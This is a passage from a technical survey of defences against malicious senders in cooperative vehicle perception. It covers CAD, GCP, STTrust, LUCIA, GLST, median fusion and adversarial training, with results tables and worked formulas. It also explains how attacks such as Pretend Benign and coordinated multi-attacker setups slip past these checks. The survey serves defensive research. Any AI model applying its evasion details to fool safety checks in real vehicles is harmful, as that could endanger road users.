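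Hu and colleagues also assume that subtracting one honest map from another leaves a difference close to zero, which may not be true on the road. It is least likely to be true when one vehicle sees something that the other can't. The very low false-alarm rate comes from simulated scenes like those in the training set, and the rate may be higher at junctions where the vehicles' views overlap little.

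Whole-map measures are also poor at catching changes to one object. The PosePert attack's half-metre shifts alter only about 50 of roughly 140,000 cells. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore designed PoseGuard to check individual objects that could affect driving. It caught 58% to 84% of these attacks, depending on the fusion model and data, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Five existing defences, including ROBOSAC, MADE and CAD, each caught less than 13%. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider the contest between attack and defence still open.

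### Space that other vehicles see as empty

In CAD (2024), vehicles check the final detections against physical evidence. Each vehicle shares a map showing which parts of the ground it sees are free and which are occupied. A detection box in space that an honest vehicle sees as free may be a spoofed object, and an occupied patch with no box may be a real object that an attacker removed from the detections.

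In the earlier study by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, CAD detected 91.5% of attacks in simulation, at a false-alarm rate of 3%. CAD works only if an honest vehicle can see the attacked area and the vehicles' positions and clocks agree. Unlike a check against the ego vehicle's view alone, it can expose a fake car in the ego vehicle's blind spot, as it did at Mcity.

CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 m² because honest vehicles also disagree slightly about where objects are. If an attacker shifts the reported box of a 4 m long car sideways by half a metre, the box covers 4 × 0.5 = 2 m² of free ground and leaves 2 m² of the car uncovered. Neither area is large enough to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these shifts but also flag more ordinary position errors.

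An attacker can also use the shared maps to find areas that no honest vehicle can see. The mutual-view attack got most of its false cars past CAD by placing them there. Vehicles could share less detail about their views, but that would also weaken the check.

### Consistency over time

A false object can look plausible in a single frame but appear suddenly, jump or vanish between frames. *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) checks both the current frame and the last few. In the current frame, it gives less weight to disagreement where the ego vehicle's own detections are uncertain, so honest senders are penalised less for detecting objects in the ego vehicle's blind spots.

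GCP's check over time covers boxes that the ego vehicle detects weakly and boxes that appear only with the sender's data. It traces each box back through five frames, and a network trained on normal motion reconstructs the box's path. A large reconstruction error or a box with no matching history raises the sender's anomaly score. Until GCP has enough frames, it relies on the current-frame check.

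To turn the scores into decisions, GCP compares them with scores from honest senders. If a sender scores L and the reference set contains n honest scores, of which r are at least as high as L, its p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (1 + n).

If two of 99 reference scores are at least as high as the sender's, p is 0.03. GCP then sorts the p-values of all m senders and finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most αj/m. It excludes the senders with the j smallest p-values. The constant α limits the expected share of honest senders among those excluded.

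Tao and colleagues chose α = 0.36. With four senders, the limits are 0.09, 0.18, 0.27 and 0.36. If the p-values are 0.03, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.70, GCP excludes the first two senders. This α is permissive, since it allows up to 36% of exclusions to be mistakes on average. At this setting, Tao and colleagues caught every attack in 389 samples, all from a single simulated scene.

They also designed an attack that concentrates its changes where the ego vehicle's perception is uncertain. In their main test, two attackers were active some of the time, and a quarter of all messages were malicious. The table gives AP@0.5 out of 100.

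| Defence | Standard gradient attack | Blind-area attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 54.8 |
| ROBOSAC | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| MADE | 77.1 | 64.0 |
| CP-Guard | 76.5 | 67.2 |
| GCP | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| *Ego vehicle alone* | *64.1* | *64.1* |
| *All senders honest, no defence* | *80.5* | *80.5* |

All four defences work reasonably well against the standard attack. Against the blind-area attack, the ego vehicle does no better with MADE than it would alone, while GCP keeps most of the benefit of cooperation. GCP needs both of its checks to do this, since AP fell to 69.2 without the check over time and to 66.0 without the check on the current frame.

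Both attacks in the table are designed to cause as many errors as possible. A single false car changes a sender's total score much less, and GCP stopped few of the later mutual-view attacks, which added or removed one car. Tao and colleagues acknowledge they did not test a "slow-drift" attack, in which false objects follow smooth, plausible paths.

### Building up trust in a sender

MATE (Multi-Agent Trust Estimator) keeps a trust score for each sender and updates it according to how well the sender's observations match other evidence. Unlike simpler checks, it considers what each vehicle should be able to see, so an honest sender need not lose trust for failing to report a car hidden from its view. This requires reliable object tracking and a good estimate of each vehicle's field of view.

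A simple trust score of this kind is (1 + agreements) / (2 + observations). A new sender starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.83 after four agreements. A sender that has been honest for 98 observations reaches 0.99. If it then turns malicious, its score drops below 0.8 only after 24 disagreements, or 2.4 seconds at ten frames per second. A practical system therefore has to give more weight to recent behaviour or penalise disagreement more than it rewards agreement. Trust scores also depend on the test used to decide what counts as agreement. MATE counts overlapping boxes as agreement, so it was among the five defences that missed nearly all of the half-metre shifts.

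PRBI, the defence proposed in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, drops the assumption that the ego vehicle's own data are clean. An attacker might shine false laser returns into the ego vehicle's lidar, for example, and every check against its own view would then start from false evidence. PRBI compares the current detections with those from the last frame it considered reliable. If two frames contain a and b boxes, of which c match, their similarity is

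c / (a + b − c).

It averaged about 0.8 between honest frames and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. When it drops too low, PRBI splits all the vehicles, including the ego vehicle, into two groups and compares each group's detections with those from the earlier frame.

PRBI estimates the number of attackers from the share of groups that pass. In a random split, each attacker has an even chance of landing in the other group, so a group has about a 2⁻ᵏ chance of containing none of the k attackers. If a quarter of the groups pass, PRBI estimates two attackers. It also counts how often each vehicle has been in a group that passed, and gradually groups the most suspicious vehicles together. PRBI needed about 2.5 checks per frame on average, and it restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack.

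PRBI assumes that the first frame is clean and that the same vehicles remain malicious. Its similarity measure also detects large attacks much better than small ones. Suppose the earlier frame has ten boxes and an attacker removes one. If the other nine still match, the similarity is 9 / (10 + 9 − 9) = 0.9. Adding one box instead gives 0.91. Both values are above the average for honest messages, so this measure alone would not mark either change as suspicious.

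### Attacks built to pass

Lin and colleagues designed STTrust as a defence against their own Pretend Benign attack, which agrees with the ego vehicle wherever the ego vehicle can check. STTrust tests each message in three steps:

- **The current frame.** The ego vehicle marks the cells where the sender's map seems to contain objects. They must overlap its own marked cells with an IoU above 0.1, and the features in the shared cells must be similar.
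- **The previous frame.** The ego vehicle shifts the sender's earlier marked cells to allow for movement and compares them with the new ones. An IoU of at least 0.45 is good, one of 0.30 or less is a serious anomaly, and anything between is a mild one.
- **The sender's history.** A new sender needs five good frames in a row before the ego vehicle uses its data. One serious anomaly or two mild ones within the last 11 results suspend it until it has had at least four good frames in a row. An almost unbroken run of serious anomalies leads to a permanent ban.

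The table compares STTrust with ROBOSAC against the white-box version of Pretend Benign on OPV2V. The scores are AP@0.5.

| Model | No defence | ROBOSAC | STTrust | Attacker perfectly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars + V2VNet | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| PointPillars + AttFusion | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| PointPillars + F-Cooper | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| SECOND + V2VNet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
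| SECOND + AttFusion | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| SECOND + F-Cooper | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

With PointPillars and V2VNet, ROBOSAC accepted the attacker every time and did not change detection performance. With PointPillars and AttFusion, it accepted the attacker in 99.7% of cases and made detection much worse. ROBOSAC fuses only the group it selects, so it probably left out honest senders that had been weakening the attack. The effect is hard to predict, though, because ROBOSAC raised the scores of two SECOND models even though it accepted the attacker at least 97.8% of the time.

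STTrust excluded attackers almost perfectly on all six models. Most of the gain came from comparing frames. The current-frame check alone rejected almost no attackers, which confirms how well Pretend Benign imitates an honest sender within a single frame. The attack's false evidence is less steady from frame to frame.

STTrust's real-world result is less informative than it looks. On V2V4Real, it raised AP@0.5 from 0.32 to 0.55, the same score as perfect exclusion. But the ego vehicle has only one collaborator in that dataset, so perfect exclusion means relying on its own sensors, and a defence that rejected every message would have scored the same.

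### Attackers who know the defence

Lin and colleagues tested STTrust against two altered versions of Pretend Benign. One kept its perturbations similar from frame to frame, and STTrust rejected it at least 98.5% of the time. The other attacked only some frames, from three in five down to one in five, and STTrust rejected it every time. At the lowest rate, the attack did so little harm that AP@0.7 was slightly higher without a defence (0.79) than with STTrust (0.78).

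These tests rule out two easy ways around the defence, but they don't cover an attacker who knows its rules and optimises against them. The smoothed attack kept the perturbation steady, whereas STTrust measures the overlap between marked cells. An attacker who knew this could aim to keep the overlap above 0.45. A sender that hid the same car in every frame might not need to, since the hidden car would be missing from both sets of cells. Lin and colleagues say that their results do not imply equal robustness to all attacks designed to be consistent over time.

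Hu and colleagues state that their work on CP-Guard+ also did not consider adaptive adversaries, who optimise their attacks to evade the detector. The CP-Guard+ classifier is a neural network, so an attacker with a copy could calculate which changes would make a false map look genuine, much as it calculates which changes would alter the detections.

To test a defence properly, the experimenter should give the attacker the defence's code and thresholds and let it solve

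maximise H(δ) subject to sₖ(δ) ≤ τₖ for every check k and every frame,

where H is the harm done by the perturbations δ, sₖ is the anomaly score from check k and τₖ is its threshold. The result to report is the harm that remains when the attack passes. A defence can be useful even if a determined attacker always gets through, provided that getting through forces it to do much less damage. Pretend Benign shows how small that sacrifice can be, since the final adjustment that let it pass the FLD defence every time weakened it only slightly.

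Measures of harm should include driving outcomes as well as AP, because a single hidden car can pass nearly all of these checks. Tests should also let the attacker behave honestly until it is trusted. Combining different kinds of evidence makes the attack harder, since a false car must then be consistent with the ego vehicle's view, the free space seen by other vehicles, and its own past motion. But if the false car moves plausibly in a place that only the attacker can see, comparing data between vehicles cannot establish whether it exists.

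### What exclusion costs honest senders

With PointPillars and V2VNet on OPV2V, STTrust rejected at least 95% of attacks but accepted only about 70% of honest messages. The history step caused most of these false rejections. Without it, STTrust accepted about 95% of honest messages but rejected only 80% of white-box attacks and 39% of the fast zero-query attacks.

Ordinary faults make this much worse. Lin and colleagues tested the same model with an attacker present and added errors to the messages:

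| Condition | Honest messages accepted | AP@0.7 with STTrust | AP@0.7, attacker perfectly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 72.6% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| One-frame delay | 72.1% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 10% of packets lost | 58.3% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 30% of packets lost | 34.4% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Position noise of 0.2 m | 4.4% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Heading noise of 0.5° | 0.1% | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With 0.2 m of position noise, the amount built into V2XSet, STTrust almost switches cooperation off. Lin and colleagues defend this by arguing that misaligned maps add little accuracy, and the last column supports their argument at the strict 0.7 threshold. But a driver might still want to know about a car behind a truck even if its box is slightly out of place, and AP@0.7 does not count such a box as correct. The packet-loss rows are not an extreme case either, since the CooperScene radios lost 38% of packets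 in one test.

The waiting period is easier to accept. Five frames take half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m. The delay matters most when another vehicle comes into range just as the ego vehicle needs its view, for instance at the start of a turn.

STTrust may also wrongly flag the most useful senders. Suppose the ego vehicle sees two cars, the sender sees twelve, and only one car appears in both views. If each car covers the same number of cells, the overlap is 1/13, or about 0.08, which is below STTrust's limit of 0.1. The ego vehicle then rejects the message and records a serious anomaly against a sender that could have shown it eleven more cars. The current-frame check accepted nearly all honest senders on OPV2V, but false alarms are a bigger risk where parked vehicles block most of the ego vehicle's view.

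Even a low false-alarm rate adds up when a vehicle repeats the test ten times per second. If each check wrongly flags an honest sender 3% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a second is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. Excluding a sender only when three of the last five checks raise an alarm would cut wrongful exclusions to about 0.03% for each set of five. The real benefit would be smaller because a blocked view or a bad position estimate usually lasts several frames, so errors tend to occur together.

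Attackers are probably rare, so an alarm is weak evidence against any one sender. CAD has a detection rate of 91.5% and a false alarm rate of 3%. If one in 1,000 senders were malicious, then out of 100,000 senders CAD would flag about 92 of the 100 attackers and 2,997 honest vehicles, so about 97% of the flagged senders would be honest. An alarm is therefore a reasonable basis for dropping a sender's map for one frame, but not for banning the sender permanently.

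A permanent ban would also let an attacker do lasting damage to honest vehicles. The roadside objects in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* made defences distrust an honest vehicle, and a ban would stay in place even when the vehicle was no longer near the object. Bans also don't reliably keep attackers out, because V2X systems let vehicles change their temporary identities to protect privacy. If the ego vehicle can't link the old identity to the new one, a banned attacker can start again as a newcomer, and an honest sender loses the trust it has built up.

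## Fusion methods that limit any one sender's influence

An ego vehicle that excludes a sender risks discarding data from an honest one. It can instead fuse every message but limit how much any one of them can change the result. Some methods change how they combine the values in each cell, and others give less weight to senders whose maps look unusual.

### Medians, and the car that only one vehicle can see

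Suppose four vehicles each send a value for the same feature in the same cell, and a high value is evidence of a car. In the first row of the table, the 5.0 comes from a malicious sender. In the second row, all four vehicles are honest, but only one has a clear view of the cell, and it sees a car there.

| Values received | Mean | Maximum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and a false 5.0 | 1.44 | 5.0 | 0.275 |
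| 0, 0, 0 and an honest 5 | 1.25 | 5 | 0 |

Taking the median nearly removes the false value, but it also removes the real car. Both rows contain one high value and three low ones, so a rule that uses only the four values in a row can't reject the false 5 and keep the real one. Capping each value has the same problem because it shrinks both 5s.

If the median excludes vehicles whose view of a cell is blocked, a car that only one vehicle can see reappears in the fused map, because the median of a single value is that value. But a malicious sender that claims to be the only one with a view of the cell then controls it completely.

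Medians limit the damage where several honest vehicles can see the same cell. If fewer than half of the values are false, the median lies within the range of the honest ones. The attacker can still move it within that range, between 0.225 and 0.275 in the first row. This shift is small, but the attacker can choose its direction separately for each of the cell's 256 numbers.

Tu and colleagues (2021) compared four ways of combining messages in V2VNet against one white-box attacker. The table gives AP@0.7 out of 100, without and then with the attack. The vehicle counts include the attacker and the victim.

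| Fusion | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.09 / 0.90 | 89.25 / 12.93 | 92.43 / 41.77 |
| Graph network with means | 82.19 / 7.55 | 89.93 / 52.31 | 92.94 / 76.18 |
| Graph network with medians | 82.11 / 12.80 | 87.12 / 67.70 | 90.75 / 86.30 |
| Graph network with soft medians | 82.19 / 21.53 | 89.67 / 61.37 | 92.49 / 84.99 |

The graph network did much better than the plain mean, even when it also used means. This is probably because it uses a learned rule to combine the incoming messages with the ego vehicle's own map, whereas a plain mean gives the ego vehicle's map the same weight as every other map. Using medians instead added another 15 points with four vehicles and 10 with six. None of the methods helped much with two vehicles, where no third vehicle can outvote the attacker.

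Without an attack, medians lowered AP by 2.8 points with four vehicles and 2.2 with six, which Tu and colleagues attribute to the information that a median discards. The soft median, a smoothed version, lowered AP by less than half a point. Because AP averages over all objects, even small losses could come largely from missing the hidden cars that cooperation is meant to reveal.

### Training the network on attacked messages

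Adversarial training leaves the fusion rule alone and changes the network's parameters θ. For each training example, the developer computes a harmful perturbation δ and then adjusts the network to detect objects correctly despite it. In symbols, the developer looks for the θ that minimises the average of

max L(θ, δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the detection error. Tu and colleagues trained V2VNet this way against one, two or three attackers that planned their perturbations together, and tested each version with four vehicles in the scene. The scores are again AP@0.7.

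| Attackers in training | No attack | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 1 | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
| 2 | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| 3 | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

The model trained on three attackers lost only about a point when every collaborator was malicious. Without an attack, it scored less than half a point below the original model. A median could not withstand this attack, because three of the four values in each cell would be false.

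The result depends on the perturbation limit. Attackers could change each number by at most 0.1, so each false map was close to the unaltered one, and the network apparently learned to ignore the small disturbance and use the rest. If a sender left a car out of its map, training could not restore the missing evidence. The attackers also had time for only one optimisation step per frame.

Models trained against one attacker were only partly protected against three, and Tu and colleagues note that developers must know the threat in advance to use this method. Retraining was much less successful against CP-FREEZER, the later attack on processing time, and made most of the tested models useless.

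### LUCIA: less attention for the odd one out

Trust-weighted fusion judges a sender by its whole map. Wang and colleagues, who designed the SOMBRA attack on attention, published a defence called LUCIA in the same 2025 paper. The ego vehicle first shrinks every map by averaging over blocks of cells and puts the results on a common scale. For each vehicle i, including itself, it then adds up the distances between that vehicle's reduced map Xᵢ and all the others:

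Dᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The trust score is

Tᵢ = 1 − exp(Dᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Dₖ),

so the vehicle whose map differs most from the rest gets the least trust. If sᵢ is the score that attention normally gives vehicle i in a cell, its new weight there is

wᵢ = Tᵢ exp(Tᵢsᵢ) / Σₖ Tₖ exp(Tₖsₖ).

Trust appears twice in each term. The outer Tᵢ reduces the sender's weight directly, and the Tᵢ in the exponent reduces how much weight the sender can gain by inflating sᵢ.

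For example, suppose five vehicles share maps, any two honest maps are 2 units apart, and the single attacker's map is 10 units from each of them. The total distance to the other maps is 16 for each honest vehicle and 40 for the attacker. The exponential turns this gap into trust scores of almost exactly 0 for the attacker and 1 for each of the others.

Wang and colleagues tested LUCIA on OPV2V against SOMBRA, with one attacker trying to hide one object. The table shows how often the ego vehicle still detected the object. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knew about LUCIA and replaced its own map with a slightly altered copy of the ego vehicle's.

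| Fusion method | Object in ego vehicle's view: ROBOSAC / LUCIA | Object out of view: ROBOSAC / LUCIA | Adaptive attack: LUCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 3.7% / 94.0% | 1.5% / 52.8% | 86.7% |
| CoAlign | 3.2% / 94.9% | 1.5% / 60.0% | 87.5% |
| Where2comm | 81.7% / 94.7% | 41.2% / 71.9% | 90.4% |
| V2VAM | 7.1% / 85.9% | 2.4% / 37.7% | 55.7% |

LUCIA did far better at keeping the target than ROBOSAC, which accepts or rejects whole groups of senders. LUCIA also added only about 1 millisecond per frame on a test vehicle's computer, compared with 300 to 1,000 milliseconds for ROBOSAC. AP alone would not have shown LUCIA's advantage, because with AttFusion and an object in view, ROBOSAC nearly always lost the target but had an AP@0.5 of 0.89, while LUCIA nearly always kept it and had 0.84.

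LUCIA was much less effective at protecting objects outside the ego vehicle's view. In some frames, the attacker may have been the only sender with a good view of the object, so ignoring its map would have removed the only available evidence. V2VAM was the hardest model to protect. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to an extra step that takes the maximum over all vehicles, which can let a strong false value through.

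The adaptive test is a useful start, but its attacker still had an average trust below 0.001 with AttFusion, so its changes must have been large compared with the normal differences between honest maps. A closer copy would be more dangerous because, with one honest collaborator present, that collaborator's map would be the outlier beside two nearly identical ones.

### How two attackers defeat LUCIA

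LUCIA calculates each sender's trust score by subtracting a fraction from 1. These fractions always add up to 1, so the formula can reduce one sender's score to 0 but cannot do this for two senders at once. If two of the five vehicles in the example are malicious and equally far from the rest, each keeps a trust score of 0.5.

If three attackers send similar false maps, the formula gives them more trust than it gives the honest vehicles. For example, if the false maps are 2 units apart, each attacker's total distance is 24 and each honest vehicle's is 32. The attackers then get full trust, and the two honest vehicles, one of which is the ego vehicle, get 0.5 each.

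In July 2026, He and colleagues compared their own defence, GLST (Global-Local Structural Trust), with LUCIA and ROBOSAC against several simultaneous attackers on OPV2V, using Where2comm fusion. With no attack, the model scored 0.91 AP@0.5.

| Attack and defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretend Benign: ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Pretend Benign: LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
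| Pretend Benign: GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Standard gradient attack: ROBOSAC | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Standard gradient attack: LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Standard gradient attack: GLST | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

LUCIA was the best of the three against one attacker but nearly useless against two. With two Pretend Benign attackers, its average trust score was 0.68 for honest vehicles and 0.62 for malicious ones. He and colleagues attribute this to a false consensus, in which the malicious maps support each other. But LUCIA also failed against the standard gradient attack, which isn't designed to look normal, and the attackers worked independently in both cases. The fixed amount of distrust may therefore explain much of the failure. The test didn't cover attackers that coordinate to make their maps similar, which could do more damage.

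LUCIA withholds the same total amount of trust whether or not any vehicle is malicious. If three honest vehicles have total distances of 6, 6 and 10, the third gets a trust score of only 0.04, even though it could have the most useful view at a junction where sightlines are blocked. With two vehicles, the total distances are always equal, so both get a trust score of 0.5 whatever they send.

### GLST: three measures of trust

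GLST avoids the fixed total by scoring each sender against the worst one. It combines three measures:

- **Global.** Gᵢ = 1 − dᵢ / max d, where dᵢ is the average distance between sender i's reduced map and the others. The ego vehicle gets the lowest distance in the group, so the defence can't silence it by mistake.
- **Local.** Lᵢ = exp(−β aᵢ / max a), where aᵢ measures how far the sender's map is from a reference map in selected cells, at three resolutions. GLST selects cells where the ego vehicle's own features are strong but its detector is uncertain.
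- **Structural.** Sᵢ = exp(−γ cᵢ / max c), where cᵢ measures how much the pattern across those cells differs from the ego vehicle's.

The constants β and γ set how sharply trust falls. The reference map is the ego vehicle's own if there are three or fewer vehicles, and otherwise an average of all maps weighted by global trust. The overall trust score and the new attention weight are

tᵢ = 0.3 Gᵢ + 0.5 Lᵢ + 0.2 Sᵢ and wᵢ′ = tᵢwᵢ / Σₖ tₖwₖ.

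He and colleagues add the three measures instead of multiplying them so that one unreliable low score can't cancel an honest sender's influence. With two attackers, removing any of the three measures lowered accuracy, and removing the local measure lowered AP@0.7 the most.

Against two Pretend Benign attackers, the average trust score was 0.32 for honest vehicles and 0.02 for malicious ones, a much clearer separation than LUCIA's. Against three or four attackers, GLST's AP@0.5 was 0.67. In other studies on OPV2V, an ego vehicle alone scored between 0.56 and 0.68, so GLST may have preserved little of the benefit of cooperation against that many attackers.

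GLST's design also leaves an opening for attacks on attention. It applies trust after the network has calculated the attention weights, so a sender with 14 times less trust can compensate by raising its attention score by ln 14, or about 2.6. LUCIA also uses trust to lower the attention score itself. He and colleagues did not test GLST against SOMBRA, an attack designed to raise attention scores.

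### Two conflicting tests of GLST

Lin and colleagues later tested GLST against their own Pretend Benign attack and got much weaker results. The table compares the two studies' main results with one attacker and a PointPillars detector on OPV2V.

| | He and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion method | Where2comm | V2VNet |
| Optimisation steps in the attack | 10 | 30 |
| AP@0.5, no attack | 0.91 | 0.91 |
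| AP@0.5, attack with no defence | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| AP@0.5, attack with GLST | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| AP@0.5, attacker perfectly excluded | Not reported | 0.89 |

The fusion method is one likely reason for the difference. GLST rescales attention weights, which Where2comm uses but V2VNet and F-Cooper don't. F-Cooper fuses features by taking their maximum. When it was used with PointPillars, GLST made box placement less accurate, lowering AP@0.7 from 0.40 to 0.31.

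But the fusion method can't fully explain GLST's failure, because GLST also failed with AttFusion, which does use attention. With a PointPillars detector, AP@0.5 stayed at 0.62, compared with 0.87 under perfect exclusion. With a SECOND detector, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, compared with 0.93 under perfect exclusion.

The attacks also differed. Lin and colleagues ran theirs for three times as many steps and set different limits in different parts of the map. Pretend Benign concentrates on places that the ego vehicle can't check, which GLST's local and structural measures largely leave out. The ego vehicle's own features are usually weak where an obstacle blocks its view, so GLST is unlikely to select those cells. A shorter optimisation may leave clearer traces in the cells that GLST examines. Neither study varied the attack and the fusion method separately, so their relative importance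 is unclear.

GLST did better on the real recordings of V2V4Real, where it raised AP@0.5 from 0.32 to 0.50, close to the 0.55 with the attacker excluded. This is weak evidence that GLST recognises attackers, because the dataset has only one collaborator, which is therefore always the worst sender in the group. The formulas give that collaborator practically the same low trust score whatever its map contains, even if it is honest, so the ego vehicle relies mainly on its own sensors.

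He et al. describe GLST as lightweight, but in the V2VNet test it increased total processing time from 32 to 61 milliseconds per frame. The total still fits within a 100-millisecond cycle on the graphics card used, but GLST adds much more time than LUCIA does.

### Why small changes barely affect trust

A whole-map score adds up differences over the entire scene. Maps from honest vehicles already differ slightly almost everywhere, so an attack on a few cells may barely change the score. Suppose a map has 140,000 cells and two honest vehicles' maps differ by 0.1 per cell on average, for a total of 14,000. An attacker that adds a difference of 2 in each of 50 cells raises the total by 100, or 0.7%, but the difference within those 50 cells rises 21-fold, from 5 to 105.

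Zhang, Zhang and Mao measured this effect with their PosePert attack, which changes about as many cells. With AttFusion, the attacker's LUCIA trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494. When they used the score as an alarm with a threshold that flagged 5% of honest traffic, it detected 6% to 10% of the single-frame attacks. LUCIA averages over blocks of cells, which probably makes small changes even harder to find because positive and negative changes in the same block cancel out.

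GLST's local measure examines fewer cells and gives extra weight to large differences by including the 90th percentile. That could help if an attack changes a large share of the selected cells, but changing one in a hundred would barely move the percentile.

PoseGuard, the object-level defence by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, solves the problem of dilution by comparing features only around individual objects. It caught 80% to 99% of the same attacks at the same false-alarm rate, but it depends on the attacker's feature values being unusually large. Against a simpler version of the attack that kept those values at normal size, it caught only 9% to 15%, while the attack still moved the box as intended in 42% to 68% of cases.

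### What a proof could cover

Neither LUCIA nor GLST has a proven limit on the harm an attacker can still do. For undefended models, Wang and colleagues treat e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1) as an upper bound on an attacker's share of the attention among N vehicles, where Δ is the largest increase in its attention score that the perturbation limit allows. They call this bound approximate, and the derivation assumes that all the other vehicles match the ego vehicle equally well. If three others have scores 2 points lower than the attacker's, the attacker gets 71% of the attention without any perturbation (Δ = 0), whereas the formula gives 25%. The formula is useful for estimating how an attack's effect changes with N, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the attacker's share.

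A median provably stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the values are false. But this guarantee covers each fused number, not the detections the network calculates from them. Small changes to these numbers could still make the detector miss a car, even if each number stays within its honest range.

The ego vehicle can limit each sender's influence by running the detection head separately on every vehicle's map, including its own, and accepting an object only if the head detects it in at least k + 1 maps. If at most k vehicles are malicious and none can pose as several, the head must have detected each accepted object in at least one honest vehicle's map. Attackers also can't remove an object detected in k + 1 honest vehicles' maps, provided that false boxes can't displace the honest ones when the system merges them.

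This guarantee has the same drawback as the median. To protect against one attacker, the ego vehicle needs two reports of each object, so it would ignore a car that only one honest vehicle can see. If it accepted single reports in blind spots to avoid this, one attacker could again invent a car there. Separate detection also can't combine two partial views of a car that neither vehicle would recognise alone, as feature fusion can.

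## Weighing bandwidth, accuracy and robustness together

Defending against a single attacker can prevent the ego vehicle from detecting hidden cars. Limited bandwidth makes this trade-off harder, because the data needed to confirm a report also use radio capacity. Most studies measure only two of bandwidth, accuracy and robustness at a time, so a designer has to combine results from different models and datasets to understand the trade-offs.

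### Sending fewer cells

He and colleagues argue that choosing cells by confidence, as Where2comm does, favours an attacker, because vehicles send confident false evidence first and the receiver then gives it extra weight. In the earlier three-cell example, the best honest cell scored 0.81. An invented car with a confidence of 0.95, in a cell where the receiver's request is also 0.95, would score 0.90 and take its place.

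The ranking may matter less than this suggests, because a malicious sender can ignore it and transmit any cells. The extra weight given to cells on arrival matters more, because it depends on a confidence value that the attacker controls.

In July 2026, He and colleagues measured how Where2comm performs on OPV2V when attacked. BIM and PGD are standard gradient attacks that differ mainly in their starting point.

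| Attack | AP@0.5, one attacker | False boxes per frame, one attacker | False boxes per frame, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Pretend Benign | 0.37 | 2.65 | 6.04 |
| PGD | 0.04 | 29.81 | 42.43 |
| BIM | near 0 | 321.22 | 266.62 |

The cruder attacks do more damage but are easy to notice. Pretend Benign adds fewer than two false boxes per frame but still cuts AP by more than half.

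These results show that Where2comm is vulnerable, but the study used a single bandwidth setting, so they don't show that sending fewer cells is the cause. Other evidence is mixed. Pretend Benign left three models that share full maps, with the same type of encoder, at 0.49 to 0.62. That fits the argument, but those tests used different attack settings. Against the SOMBRA attack, Where2comm held up better than three full-map models. A direct test would be simple because one trained Where2comm model works at many bandwidths. An experimenter could run the same attack while the senders transmit all cells, then a tenth, then a hundredth.

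A tight bandwidth budget also limits an attacker, if the ego vehicle enforces it. If a sender can transmit only 64 cells and each fake car takes nine, it could invent about seven cars. That would limit an attack that floods the scene with fake cars, but not one that targets a single car.

Sending fewer cells also leaves less overlap for a defence to check. Suppose the ego vehicle and an honest sender each see ten cars, five of them in common. If each car covers the same number of cells, their maps overlap by 5/15, or 0.33, which is above the minimum of 0.1 set by the STTrust defence. If the sender leaves out the five cars that the ego vehicle already sees, the overlap is zero and STTrust rejects an honest message. *Rate-Distortion Optimized Communication for Collaborative Perception* (2025) reports that selecting data by mutual information, a measure of how much two sources share, cut message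 volume by 60% for detection. If a rule like this removes data the receiver already has, the defence loses the data it needs for its comparison.

Some overlap evidently remains, because the LUCIA and GLST defences still recovered most of the accuracy lost to one Pretend Benign attacker in the Where2comm tests. A sender could also guarantee some overlap by including a coarse map of the whole scene, which takes about 0.3 KB in the format that Yazgan and colleagues designed.

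The ego vehicle could instead use its request as a filter and discard any cell it didn't ask for. An attacker could then no longer directly overwrite cells the ego vehicle sees well. But the ego vehicle would lose the second view that improves its boxes there and the overlap it needs to judge the sender. Both remedies need testing under attack.

### Compression under attack

Storing each feature-map value in fewer bits saves bandwidth but adds little security. *CoSDH* (2025) nearly halved the size of its messages by using 16-bit numbers, with no significant loss of accuracy. But even 8-bit numbers barely weakened the HetPoison attack.

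A system that tolerates compression well may still be easy to attack. *STAMP* (2025) reports only minor changes in accuracy when vehicles share far fewer channels, yet the same system lost nearly all of its accuracy to HetPoison. GenComm, which sends just two numbers per cell, withstood HetPoison fairly well in simulation, but a slower white-box search lowered its AP@0.5 from 0.880 to 0.369, so even a very small message can carry a damaging attack. That search took seconds per frame, which is too slow to use on the road.

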